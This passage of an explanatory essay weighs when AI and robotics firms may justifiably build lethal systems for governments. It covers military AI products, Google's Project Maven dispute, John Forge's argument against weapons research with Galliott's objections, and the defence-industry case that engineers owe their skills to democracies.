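# When AI and robotics firms are justified in building systems that can kill for a government

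## What AI and robotics firms do for armed forces, and how the dispute began

Armed forces buy artificial intelligence (AI) and robots from private firms, and the trade has grown quickly since the late 2010s. Some of these firms built their business on government work, such as Palantir, an American data-analysis company founded in 2003, and Anduril, an American maker of drones and other weapons. Others, such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, make most of their money from civilian customers. The firms' military products range from stock-keeping software to drones that can find and strike a target. Staff, executives and philosophers disagree about which of these anyone should build, and on what conditions. The largest buyer is the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025.

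### From stock-keeping to autonomous weapons

"Military AI" covers work too varied for a single moral judgment. A programmer who helps an army order boots and one who trains a drone to recognise soldiers both work on it, but few people would judge them alike. One way to sort the work is by how much human decision-making separates the product from a death, and five levels are enough for most purposes.

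Office and logistics software lies furthest from the fighting. *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (Terrill, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the US Army gave a Palantir subsidiary a $48.1 million contract for software that tracks ammunition from the factory until a soldier fires it. The new program replaces nine older ones. Nobody uses it to pick targets, but an army that knows where its shells are can keep firing for longer, which matters to the Pentagon. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference the same month that the department was already good at using data tactically but bad at joining up its supply chains for a war of three or six months, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

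Firms also supply software for intelligence analysis, which turns raw sensor data into something an analyst can use. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, began with this work in 2017. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, describes it as a pilot project to build AI that interprets drone and satellite footage. A current product is TITAN (Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node), a mobile ground station that gathers data from many sensors. The Army ordered $192 million worth from Palantir and Anduril in September 2026 and expects eight stations within 18 months (Lawrence, 2026, *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*). As the word "targeting" in the name suggests, little separates this work from choosing targets. For example, a picture labelled "missile launcher" counts as intelligence until an officer adds its coordinates to a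 strike list.

Targeting-support software proposes or ranks targets while a person approves each attack. The leading example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and combines many streams of intelligence to show commanders possible targets, among other things. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the American campaign against Iran that the Pentagon named Operation Epic Fury. Harper also reports Stanley's statement that the system helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The figure comes from an official who was praising the system, and it doesn't show how many of those strikes would have happened anyway, how many hit their intended targets, or who died in them.

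Some drones and robots carry weapons, but a person steers them remotely and decides when to fire. The familiar example is the MQ-9 Reaper, an American surveillance and attack aircraft whose crew sits on the ground, sometimes on another continent. Ukrainian units use small tracked vehicles armed with a machine gun, which a soldier drives by radio from a shelter. People use the word "autonomous" loosely, and *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, applies it to the Reaper. The aircraft can fly parts of a mission without a hand on the controls, but people choose whom it kills.

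Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it chooses targets, in a limited mechanical sense, and attacks them without further human action. Such weapons are older than modern AI. Since the 1990s Israel Aerospace Industries has sold the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives on enemy radar when it detects the signal. Radar is easy to recognise because it emits a signal. Machine learning could make it possible to do the same with targets that don't, such as trucks, guns and people.

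Several firms now work close to that line. Helsing, a German startup, makes the HX-2 drone. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) calls it an "AI strike drone" and shows it on display at a German army innovation centre in February 2026. Helsing advertises that the drone can search for a target and attack it when jamming has cut the radio link, and that a human stays in charge of the critical decisions. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, sells a guidance module that lets a pilot lock a small attack drone onto a target and leave it to fly the last few hundred metres itself. Either product is an autonomous weapon if the operator only marks out an area and the drone picks the vehicle to hit, but not if a person has already picked that vehicle. The same airframe, camera and processor can serve for both, so the difference may come down to a setting or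 a software update. This matters to engineers who are willing to work on remotely operated drones but not on autonomous ones.

### Weapons work and dual-use systems

From here on, "weapons work" means designing, building or adapting a system whose intended use includes killing or wounding people, or choosing whom to attack. This includes targeting support, armed drones and autonomous weapons. It excludes ammunition-tracking software, which helps armed forces kill only indirectly, and a ground station like TITAN is a debatable case. The definition depends on intended use because almost anything can help an army, and a definition that included every supplier of steel or spreadsheets would be too broad to be useful.

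Campaigners draw a similar line. In June 2026 a group of organisations and individuals called on tech companies and states to stop providing AI for the "kill chain", the military's name for the steps from finding a target to destroying it. The appeal, Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), would let them provide other AI products if they make sure that these do not cause or contribute to violations of international law.

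Dual-use systems are harder to classify. These are products designed for civilian purposes, such as walking robots or language models, that can also serve military ones. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) traces the concept to the United States in the 1980s, where it was a strategy for managing and expanding military innovation with the help of civilian research. Military use was therefore planned, although the term makes it sound accidental. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia are AI researchers in Montreal who want colleagues to refuse military funding, but their point about planning holds regardless of that position, because governments that pay for "basic" research often have uses in mind.

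Language models are the most important dual-use system in 2026. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven firms (Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX) to use their AI on its classified networks. The Watch, a US military magazine, quotes the department as saying the aim was to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments". That could cover very different uses. The magazine notes that AI can shorten the time it takes to find and strike a target, and that it can also organise maintenance and supply. The same model might summarise a repair manual or a list of possible targets, and the people who trained it would not know which.

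In May 2026, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Google's models, told a reporter that such models were still too large and too slow to run aboard something like a drone (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The researcher was worried nonetheless, because the contracts that firms sign today set the terms for more capable models later.

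### Who buys, who sells, and for how much

The sums going to AI firms are still modest by the standards of the arms trade. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists looked at nine notable AI firms with Pentagon business and found that the department had earmarked more than $5.8 billion for their work in a single fiscal year. That is roughly 0.6% of its budget, which is close to $1 trillion. Five older contractors (Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman) receive about a third of the money the Pentagon commits to contracts each year.

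Many of the larger figures in the press are contract ceilings, the most the government may spend under a contract, which it may never reach. The ceiling for the Maven Smart System passed $1 billion in 2025. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite a count in which the potential value of the Pentagon's AI spending rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between 2022 and 2023. This sixteenfold rise is in what the department has allowed itself to spend, and is much weaker evidence of what suppliers have received.

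Investors expect defence technology to grow. Venture capital for it rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook data cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Pentagon has also become easier to sell to. It increasingly buys through "Other Transaction" agreements, which are exempt from the standard purchasing rules and can take a firm straight from a prototype to full production. It made about 1,700 of these awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024. The 2024 awards were worth $18 billion and covered much besides AI. Congress receives a yearly list of the awards, but the public does not, and they are missing from the database people normally use to look up government contracts. This can make it hard for outsiders, and quite possibly a supplier's own staff, to learn what a firm has agreed to do.

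The United States is one of many customers. Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland signed for the Maven Smart System in November 2026. Most NATO members have agreed to raise military spending to 5 per cent of national income by 2035, and part of the money will go to research. Ukraine buys from its own young drone industry and from abroad. Israel has bought cloud computing from Google and Amazon, and journalists have reported that its military has worked closely with Microsoft. So the same few suppliers serve a country under invasion, neighbours that fear they may be next, and governments whose conduct in war is being challenged in international courts. Any judgement about whether a firm may build weapons for a government therefore has to consider which government it is.

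### The ethics of war in brief

Most sides in the dispute use terms from just war theory, the branch of ethics about when going to war is justified and what those who fight may do. The theory goes back to Christian writers such as Augustine and Thomas Aquinas, and much of it is now part of international law.

Three of its conditions for going to war matter most here. A country must have a just cause, which today usually means defending itself or another country against attack. A legitimate authority must make the decision, normally the government and never a company or a private militia. And war must be a last resort, after other ways of stopping the wrong have failed or clearly would fail.

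Once the fighting has begun, two further rules apply. Discrimination requires that attacks be aimed only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military gain. Suppose a commander wants to bomb a bridge that enemy tanks are using, and expects the blast to kill two civilians in a nearby house. Discrimination allows the attack, since the bridge is the target and the deaths are a side effect. Proportionality might allow it just before an offensive but forbid it a week later, when the tanks have gone.

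Traditional just war theory separates the rules about when to go to war from the rules about how to fight, so a soldier can fight justly in an unjust war or commit crimes in a just one. This scheme fits engineers badly because, although they can help soldiers discriminate between combatants and civilians by making a weapon more accurate, they often finish their work years before anyone knows which war it will be used in.

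### Google and Project Maven

Silicon Valley owes much of its existence to military money. Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the companies that gave the place its name, won defence contracts for silicon chips after its founding in 1957, and a Pentagon research agency paid for much early work on computing and the internet. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes how ties weakened in the 1990s, when military budgets shrank after the Cold War and a new generation of companies found that consumers paid better. Relations grew worse in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American government surveillance. Two years later the defence secretary, Ash Carter, went to Stanford University to ask for a fresh start, and opened a Pentagon office a few miles from Google's headquarters.

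Google's part in Project Maven was an early result of this courtship. The company supplied computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images, so that analysts would not have to watch hours of drone footage. When the contract became widely known inside the company in 2018, thousands of employees protested and some resigned. Many had never thought of themselves as working in defence. Google's unofficial motto had been "Don't be evil", and its staff had taken it more seriously than executives who saw the military as a promising new customer.

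The dispute was about labelling footage, a fairly early step in the chain. Google, whose software did the labelling, maintained that this use was non-offensive. The protesters replied, in effect, that people who label footage for an air force are helping it to choose targets. They were right about where the programme was heading, since the name Maven now belongs to a targeting system. But Google let its contract lapse, and the programme developed in that direction with other suppliers.

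Google also published a set of AI principles in 2018. Nolan recounts that it pledged in them not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The pledge did not rule out all military work. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said at the time that Google would continue to help armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge. Two of its leaders, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote in an accompanying post that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security. A little over a year later, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", despite renewed staff protests. By then Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had fallen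 out with the Pentagon because it would not accept such terms.

These disputes have produced four positions. The strictest is that nobody should design weapons for any customer or cause. Others hold nearly the opposite view, that citizens of a democracy owe it their skills and that engineers who refuse leave its defence to someone else. Many firms think they may supply armed forces, but disagree about whether to set their own limits or accept every lawful use. Some people think weapons work is right when their country is fighting a just war and wrong in peacetime.

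## The view that nobody should design weapons

John Forge, a philosopher of science at the University of Sydney, has argued for about twenty years that nobody should design weapons, for any government or cause. His interest began with the atomic bomb, which scientists conceived because they feared Nazi Germany, and which the United States dropped on Japan. In *The Case Against Weapons Research* (2014), Forge describes weapons research as the design of new or improved weapons and of the structures that go with them. Elsewhere he includes the software that armed forces need for command and control, so a programmer working on targeting support is in the same position as an engineer working on a drone's warhead.

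Forge was once less strict. In *The Morality of weapons research* (2004) he allowed exceptions for engineers who had a strong assurance that the results would serve only as a just means in a just cause. He later decided that no engineer could have that assurance. According to a review by the philosopher Leveringhaus, Forge held by 2019 that weapons research is neither permissible nor excusable.

### Forge's argument

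The argument has five steps:

1. It is wrong to harm people without justification.
2. It is also wrong to knowingly give others the means to harm, unless the harm is justified.
3. The only justification, in either case, is good reason to believe that the act will prevent at least as much harm as it causes.
4. A weapon design is knowledge, and people can build from it anywhere, for as long as a copy survives.
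5. A designer therefore cannot know how people will use the design, and cannot have the good reason that would justify making it.

It follows that designing a weapon is always wrong.

Forge needs the second step, which he calls the means principle, because designers don't hurt anyone at work. In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), he imagines a weapons scientist, J, who protests that she only does experiments and calculations, and that nobody gets hurt, "not even any lab animals". Forge answers her with the means principle. Most people accept something like it. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man shouting that he will kill his neighbour can't excuse himself afterwards by saying that he only sold a knife. It is hard to believe that none of the blame passes to a supplier, though how much does is a further question.

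The fourth step is that designs outlast the weapons made from them. Mikhail Kalashnikov invented his assault rifle in 1946 to protect the Soviet Union. Forge grants that the North Vietnamese army used it justly, to defend its homeland, but Soviet soldiers later carried it into Afghanistan and Al Qaeda used it to kill civilians in Iraq. The rifles used in Vietnam have presumably rusted away, but at least ten countries have manufactured the rifle and many others have copied it. In 2006 Kalashnikov told *The Times* that he didn't worry when people used his guns for national liberation or defence, but was distressed to see them used on peaceful people.

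A designer can lose control much faster than that. Leo Szilard, the physicist who did most to start work on the atomic bomb, pressed for the research from 1935 because he feared that German scientists would build one first. By 1945 it was clear that Germany had no bomb programme. That June, Szilard and several colleagues urged the American government to demonstrate the weapon on an uninhabited island. The government ignored them and bombed two cities. Szilard lost control of the bomb without anyone stealing or copying the design, because the government he meant it for used it for another purpose.

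Forge thinks that engineers cannot avoid the problem by choosing which kind of weapon to work on. Even a defensive weapon such as a missile shield can help a country attack, because it can stop the retaliation after a first strike. The Soviet Union saw the "Star Wars" programme that Ronald Reagan announced in 1983 this way. An accurate bomb that lets a pilot hit a bridge and spare the hospital beside it would also help a pilot who wanted to hit the hospital. Weapons built to deter can end up in ordinary wars, as when the United States rearmed cruise missiles that had carried nuclear warheads in Europe and fired them in the Gulf Wars.

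Adam Henschke, an Australian philosopher, takes nearly the opposite view in *Weapons for pacifism*. He suggests that because war does so much damage, there may be a moral duty to design weapons that serve pacifist ends, and missile shields are among the candidates he considers. Some weapons are much harder to abuse than others, even though Forge is right that an aggressor can find a use for any shield. An invader could use a small drone that can only ram other drones in the air to protect a column of tanks, but not to massacre a village. Forge asks whether a weapon could ever serve an unjust war. Any weapon could, so his test gives the same result for this drone as for nerve gas.

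### What an artefact is for

Forge does not want to condemn everyone whose inventions have killed someone. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), an exchange with the military ethicist Jai Galliott, he therefore distinguishes between three kinds of purpose an artefact can have. The primary purpose is what the designer meant it to do. For an assault rifle, this is to kill or injure people by shooting them. A derivative purpose depends on the primary one. For example, a guard can stop a fight by pointing the rifle, but only because everyone knows it can kill. A secondary purpose is accidental, as when a soldier puts a flower in the barrel to cheer up the barracks.

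Forge always holds designers responsible for the primary purpose of what they design. A truck's primary purpose is to haul heavy goods. Driving one into a crowd is a secondary use, so he doesn't hold the designer responsible when a terrorist does it. He considers deterrence a purpose derived from killing, so an engineer who wants to build a deterrent has to build something that kills.

Most AI is more like the truck. A language model's primary purpose is to answer questions and write text, and the people who trained it have not done weapons research in Forge's sense, even if an officer later asks it about targets. An engineer who adapts the same model to rank targets has designed something new, with a different primary purpose. But the makers of the original model can't rely on the truck defence forever, because Forge also holds scientists responsible for outcomes that they foresee or ought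 to foresee, according to Michael Arribas-Ayllon and Kristrún Gunnarsdóttir's review of his 2008 book, *The Responsible Scientist*. Google's engineers now know that their models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, so they know more about the likely uses than a truck designer knows about terrorists.

### Building tanks and designing them

In his debate with Galliott, Forge says that the Soviet factories that built T-34 tanks to fight Germany were "altogether justified", but he does not say the same of the tank's designers. A worker who helped build a T-34 in 1943 knew which war it was for, and that tank would soon be scrap. The design outlasted the war, and Soviet troops used tanks of the same design to put down the East German rising of 1953 and the Hungarian Revolution of 1956. Forge considers neither use justified.

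This is an odd pair of judgments, since a factory can't build a tank that nobody has designed. Soviet engineers had finished the T-34 before Germany invaded in June 1941. If they had all followed Forge's rule, the factories would have gone on making older, weaker tanks. Forge can hold both judgments consistently, because it is sometimes right to use something that was wrong to create. But he then has to accept that a country's justified defence may depend on its engineers having done wrong a few years earlier.

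The T-34 also shows a gap between the third and fifth steps of the argument. The third step requires good reason to believe that a design will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. In the fifth, Forge applies this test to designers but makes it far stricter, requiring good reason to believe that the design "will only have justified uses". The T-34 fails the stricter test because Soviet troops used it to suppress the risings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. It probably passes the weaker one easily. The suppression of the two risings killed roughly 2,500 Hungarians and several dozen East Germans, and only some of them were killed by tanks. The German invasion killed more than 20 million Soviet citizens, and a German victory would have killed many more.

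Forge could answer that this is hindsight. His "practical argument" in *The Real Costs of War* is that a designer has to justify the work when she decides to do it, before the facts she would need are available. He is right that nobody in 1940 could have known about Budapest. But people often have good reason to believe something without knowing it. A doctor who prescribes a new drug weighs the likely benefits against the likely harms, even though she can't list everything it will do over the next thirty years. A weapon could also have good uses that its designer did not foresee, so ignorance of the future does not by itself count against designing it.

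An engineer could instead do what the philosopher Thomas Douglas calls a "use assessment" in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. Douglas is writing about scientific knowledge that others might misuse. The researcher works out its likely uses and decides, partly on that basis, whether to go ahead. Applied to weapons, this would still rule out a good deal, such as anything cheap to copy and useful for terrorising civilians. It would also make engineers take Szilard's experience seriously, because designers tend to imagine their current government using their weapons against the enemy they fear now. But it would not rule out all weapons design. Forge's evidence about the long life of designs supports a strong presumption against the work, and he needs the stricter test to turn that presumption into a ban.

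### When the design is software

Turning the drawing of a tank into a tank takes a steelworks, a factory and thousands of workers. A software file is already the product, and another copy costs almost nothing. A government that obtains a drone's targeting software still needs drones, but these are cheap and many countries make them. For software, Forge's distinction between designing and producing therefore almost disappears, and so does the permission he gives to people who only produce. An AI engineer has less of an excuse in this respect than a rifle designer does.

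On the other hand, a supplier can sometimes take software back. Forge suggested something similar in 2007, when he still made an exception for work under an immediate threat of attack. Scientists would form a collective, keep the copyright or patent on their designs, and license them to state weapons producers until the threat had passed. Any remaining weapons would then be destroyed. He conceded that readers might call this utopian. It surely is for rifles, but a firm that runs a model on its own servers can end a customer's access within hours.

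This weakens the fifth step of the argument. Kalashnikov would have had to foresee sixty years of wars, but an engineer whose firm can withdraw a product only has to judge how one customer will behave until the next chance to withdraw it, which is difficult but not impossible. The firm loses this advantage once the software leaves its servers. It may have no way to switch off a copy on a classified network, and an enemy can recover the processor from a crashed drone.

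Software also goes out of date. A Kalashnikov from the 1950s still fires, but a program that has learned to recognise one army's vehicles from photographs will do worse when that army covers them with nets and metal cages, so someone has to keep retraining it. But Forge worries most about know-how, which outlasts any version of a program. A method for keeping a camera locked on a moving target after the radio link fails will work on other vehicles and in later wars, and engineers take it with them when they change jobs. So an engineer who adapts an existing model for one customer, on terms the firm can revoke, has a much better answer to Forge than one who publishes a new way for drones to pick out people.

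### Galliott's objections

Galliott has worked for armed forces in Australia and abroad. He agrees with Forge that designers are responsible for the uses they intend and those they could reasonably foresee, including civilian deaths when a weapon goes wrong. But he concludes that capable engineers should stay and make the weapons better, and that in some circumstances they have a duty to do so.

One of his objections is that Forge's reasoning would condemn technology in general. Cars kill people too, but we regulate cars and drivers rather than stop designing cars. According to Forge, David Resnik made the same objection in a 2014 review of Forge's book *Designed to Kill*. Forge answers both critics that killing is not the primary purpose of a car or a truck, and that weapons are the only artefacts whose primary purpose is to kill.

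This reply succeeds. Making a car less deadly improves it, whereas a rifle that can't hurt anyone fails as a rifle. If, as Galliott thinks, it matters little that killing is among a weapon's intended uses, it is hard to say why a chemist who develops nerve gas should feel worse than one who develops a pesticide that sometimes poisons farm workers. But Forge does not make clear how the designer's purpose, which he uses to excuse the car designer, fits with the comparison of harms he uses to say what could justify a weapon. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, so the amount of harm can't be what separates cars from rifles.

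Galliott also objects that the view makes no distinctions of degree. Large teams design modern weapons, and some members seem more responsible than others. Forge replies that responsibility doesn't come in degrees but blame does. This answers part of the objection, because he can blame a junior tester less than a chief designer. In *The Responsible Scientist*, as Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir note, he also accepts that a person's role in a corporation can reduce the blame. They still think he treats scientists as too isolated and says too little about competition for money, pressure from superiors and information that employers conceal. All of these affect an engineer at a large AI firm who may not know who the customer is. Forge also advises both the tester and the chief designer not to do the work at all, so Galliott's objection still stands on whether weapons work can be more or less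 wrong, as opposed to more or less blameworthy.

Forge also seems inconsistent about what designers are responsible for. He first says they are responsible for particular killings only if they had reason to expect the weapon to be used in that conflict. On this view, Paul Mauser, who designed a carbine in 1898, is not to blame for the German death squads that used it to shoot at least a million people in the Soviet Union. A few pages later, Forge says that Kalashnikov could not have foreseen the use of his rifle in East Germany in 1953, but is nevertheless responsible for it, among others.

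Galliott's most serious objection is that Forge ignores the harm that weapons designers could prevent. Software might abort a strike when it recognises a Red Cross symbol, or use stored locations of schools and hospitals to keep a weapon from firing at them. States that stay out of humanitarian crises because they fear casualties might intervene if machines took the risks. Forge answers that if everyone agreed to stop designing weapons, there would be no such weapons, which would be good. That may be so, but it doesn't help an engineer whose country faces an enemy that has not agreed. Forge also answers that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy, and most of the disagreement is about whether this is true.

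### Whether failing to prevent harm is ever wrong

Forge takes this premise from the American philosopher Bernard Gert, who holds that morality requires people not to cause harm but only encourages them to prevent it. On this view, someone who rescues a stranger deserves praise, but someone who doesn't has broken no rule. So in Forge's argument, preventing harm could in principle make it permissible to design a weapon, but it could never make it wrong to refuse.

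The premise is very hard to believe as a general claim. Almost everyone would blame a man who let a child drown in a shallow pond because he didn't want to get his shoes wet, and they would blame a lifeguard even more. Gert can explain the lifeguard's duty, since one of his moral rules is to do one's duty, and some jobs consist of preventing harm. Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir report that Forge, in his 2008 book, similarly gives scientists positive duties to prevent harm where they have the right expertise, and recommends that they work on global problems such as health and food production. If a plant scientist can have a duty to help prevent a famine, those who hold the premise need to explain why an engineer could never have a duty to help prevent a massacre.

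Forge could make the weaker claim that we often ought to prevent harm but may not do so by wrongful means. Most people accept this in other cases, such as when a surgeon could kill one patient for organs that would save five. But Forge can use this claim to answer Galliott only if designing weapons is already wrong, and that depends on the argument that designers can't know how their weapons will be used. Where an engineer has fairly good evidence about how people will use a design, Forge needs another reason for saying that the people it would have protected don't count.

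Galliott's Red Cross example is a hard case for this reason. An engineer who adds that check to an existing missile is improving a weapon, which Forge's definition covers, but the missile can already kill and the new code only gives it a way to stop. The code might do harm indirectly, for example by making commanders more willing to fire. An engineer could reasonably refuse on those grounds, but the refusal would rest on a prediction about commanders that could be wrong.

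### Pacifists, and people who refuse one customer

Forge's 2019 book *The Morality of Weapons Research* leaves open that people and states may defend themselves, and does not rest on pacifist assumptions. Pacifists think that war is always wrong, so they must condemn the crew of a T-34 in 1943 as well as the tank's designer. On Forge's view, a country under invasion could build more of a drone that already exists, but its engineers could not design a better one. That is a severe restriction in a war where each side changes its equipment every few months to get round the other's jamming.

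Other people object to a particular customer. In 2024 Google employees held sit-ins against the company's cloud-computing contract with Israel. A person can join such a protest without thinking that all military work is wrong, and might be willing to do the same job for Ukraine. This kind of refusal is easier to defend than Forge's because it depends on facts about one government's conduct. It can also lapse when the government changes. Forge would warn these engineers that a design made for a government they trust may end up in other hands.

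Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had a mixture of these motives. During the Second World War he worked on predicting the flight paths of aircraft so that anti-aircraft guns could hit them. Afterwards a researcher on a guided-missile project asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for a government defence committee. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* published his letter in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that handing over scientific information was not necessarily innocent. He believed that guided missiles would serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and said he would not publish any more work that might do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists.

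Wiener was not a pacifist, since he had done war work himself, but he no longer trusted his own government. He came closest to Forge in thinking that scientists lose control of what they hand over. His own paper already belonged to the government, and he told the researcher who wanted it that he was free to request it from them.

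## The view that citizens of a democracy owe it their skills

Wiener decided after the war that he owed the American military no more help. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, thinks American engineers do owe it their help and that most of them have forgotten why. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, write that Silicon Valley's engineers have "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". Executives at other defence firms make similar arguments, and Galliott makes a philosophical case for the idea.

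### Debts, rivals and just war

Karp and Zamiska give two reasons for thinking that engineers owe a debt to the state. The first is that the state made the industry's rise possible, so the industry should support it. Fairchild Semiconductor's parent company built reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's spy satellites, and for a time after the Second World War all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles came from Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley. The second is that today's programmers enjoy "the protection of the American security umbrella" while being "responsible for none of its costs". Karp and Zamiska add that the people best placed to build AI weapons are also the most reluctant, and would rather make another app than risk their friends' disapproval.

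In April 2026 Palantir condensed the book into 22 points, titled *The Technological Republic, in brief*. The summary calls the obligation a "moral debt", proposes universal national service, and warns that America's adversaries will build AI weapons without stopping for "theatrical debates". It adds that an American Marine who wants a better rifle should get one, and applies the same principle to software. It argues that the country can keep debating whether to fight abroad while equipping the people it has sent.

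Others put more weight on the danger. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, wrote in his 2024 essay *The Defense Reformation* that the United States was in a "state of undeclared emergency" because of China. Palmer Luckey, a founder of Anduril, cites the refusals of large technology firms as part of the case for his company. Michigan Public (2024) quotes him as saying that Google, Facebook and Apple had the expertise in AI and robotics but would not work with the national security community. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he called this a "national divorce" and a very dangerous experiment.

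Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, told Congress in December 2024 that war games suggest the United States would run out of critical munitions in less than a week of war with China (*Opening Statement of Christian Brose*, 2024). He also said that China has more than two hundred times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. Much of his statement also appears in Anduril's paper *Rebuild the Arsenal*, which calls for "orders of magnitude more weapons".

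Trae Stephens, another of Anduril's founders, appeals to just war theory. In Intelligencer's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (2023), he calls the theory one of the core reasons for starting the company, because accurate weapons let a country fight as ethically as possible. But he uses only part of the theory. In a later interview, Sourcery's *Trae Stephens on Anduril's Origins, Palantir DNA, Just War Theory*, he says "just cause" depends on how good the information is and whether a strike will solve the problem. Both matter when judging a strike, but just cause concerns the reason for the war, which can be unjust even when the army's information is excellent.

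Galliott borrows the philosopher James Garvey's idea that "can" sometimes implies "ought", so that people with more power and resources have a stronger duty to act when problems arise. He applies this to arms companies, which are well placed to foresee how a learning weapon might go wrong, and fixing it afterwards costs more. He also defends what he calls a "realist social contract view", in which a society needs some people to be "tools of the state", and a designer might even do wrong by refusing work that everyone else has approved and requires of him.

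### Who profits

Nearly all of these writers make money from the work they recommend. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that Palantir has received at least $1.4 billion from the Pentagon since 2008, and that its defence revenue grew by an average of 50 per cent a year over the past decade. *Anduril's AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* (Rumage, 2026) reports that Anduril has a contract that could reach $20 billion. Hollis Robbins writes in *The Technological Republic (Review)* that the book builds slowly to the conclusion that Palantir is the answer to the world's problems.

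In *Our Duties as Defense Technologists*, Joe Lonsdale, who invests in defence companies, warns that some people in the business may not admit to themselves that their work has led them to take a militaristic stance. He thinks they may promote good technology but must not push the country towards war, since that decision belongs to voters and their representatives. Promoting technology and pushing for war are hard to separate, because a firm that tells Congress how soon the missiles would run out is describing both a product and a threat.

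The writers' shares in the company are a reason to check their figures with more than usual care, but they don't make the reasoning any better or worse. Stephens may well be sincere. WIRED's *The Military Industrial Complexes Trae Stephens* (2024) traces his wish to defend the country to the attacks of 11 September 2001, when he was still at school.

### The argument laid out

None of them states the argument formally, but it comes to roughly this:

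1. Everyone in a country benefits from its defence.
2. People who benefit from a shared effort owe a fair share of it.
3. Engineers can contribute something that others cannot.
4. Rival states will build AI weapons whatever engineers in democracies do.
5. Such weapons are safer in the hands of democracies.

It is supposed to follow that engineers in a democracy ought to help build its weapons.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed a version of the principle of fair shares in 1955. For example, if households in a village below sea level take turns repairing the dyke, a family that stays dry but never helps with the repairs is taking advantage of its neighbours, even if it never asked for a dyke.

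The American philosopher Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that people can't create obligations by handing out benefits. If your neighbours set up a loudspeaker system and take turns entertaining the street, you don't owe them a day at the microphone because you laughed at some of the jokes. He is right about this case, because people can reasonably do without jokes. But hardly anyone can reasonably do without protection from invasion, so defence is much more like a dyke that keeps out floods.

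The argument from historical debt is weaker. The government received the satellite equipment and missiles it paid for, and suppliers don't normally owe a customer gratitude seventy years later. Public money also paid for research that led to the internet, but everybody who shops online has benefited from that, not only technology firms. It is also unclear why the debt should fall on a programmer who joined a firm last year and wasn't born when the Navy bought its missiles.

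### Whether taxes already pay the share

Karp and Zamiska are wrong that engineers bear none of the costs of American defence. The Pentagon's budget comes to about $3,000 a year for each person in the country, and well-paid engineers contribute more than most through their taxes. Likewise, a family in the village that pays a levy so the council can hire labourers for the dyke has done its share.

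Money is not always enough, though. If the dyke is about to give way at night and there is nobody to hire, everyone who can carry a sandbag ought to come. Democracies already demand some contributions in person, such as jury service, which a rich man can't pay to avoid. So engineers might owe their work as well as their taxes if the government couldn't get the work by paying for it.

This may have been nearly true in 2018, when Google's staff protested against Project Maven, but it is much less true now. Stephens says that defence technology was a pariah in Silicon Valley when Anduril started in 2017 and that almost nothing is as popular today. Investors now back it too, and Google itself has agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. The government may still lack particular skills, but it no longer faces a general boycott.

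The executives' own accounts also suggest that engineers were not the main cause of the problem. Brose blames the shortage of munitions mostly on governments that asked for small numbers of very complicated weapons. In its 2024 budget request, the Pentagon planned to buy only 118 long-range anti-ship missiles. Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022) summarises an earlier Anduril document that is almost entirely about purchasing rules. Sankar begins with a Pentagon dinner in 1993 at which officials told contractors to prepare for deep cuts. If these accounts are right, a programmer who leaves Google for Anduril does little about the main problem, which Congress and the Pentagon would have to fix.

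It also seems odd to repay a debt by taking a well-paid job. The American Conservative's *Battle Hymn of the Technological Republic* (2025) notes that Britain's upper classes suffered the heaviest losses of the First World War in proportion to their numbers. An engineer in California with a good salary and company shares makes no such sacrifice. Palantir's proposal for universal service is more consistent, because the country would fight only "if everyone shares in the risk and the cost". Sankar has at least taken an oath as an officer in an Army unit for technology executives. But a law requiring everyone to serve would differ from a special duty on engineers to work for arms makers.

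### Rivals and safer hands

Rival states will very likely build AI weapons. UTS's *Palintir CEO talks morals* (2025) restates the worry that China and Russia are recruiting their brightest people for national projects. If a democracy's engineers all refused to build such weapons, the weapons would still exist, which is a serious problem for Forge's view.

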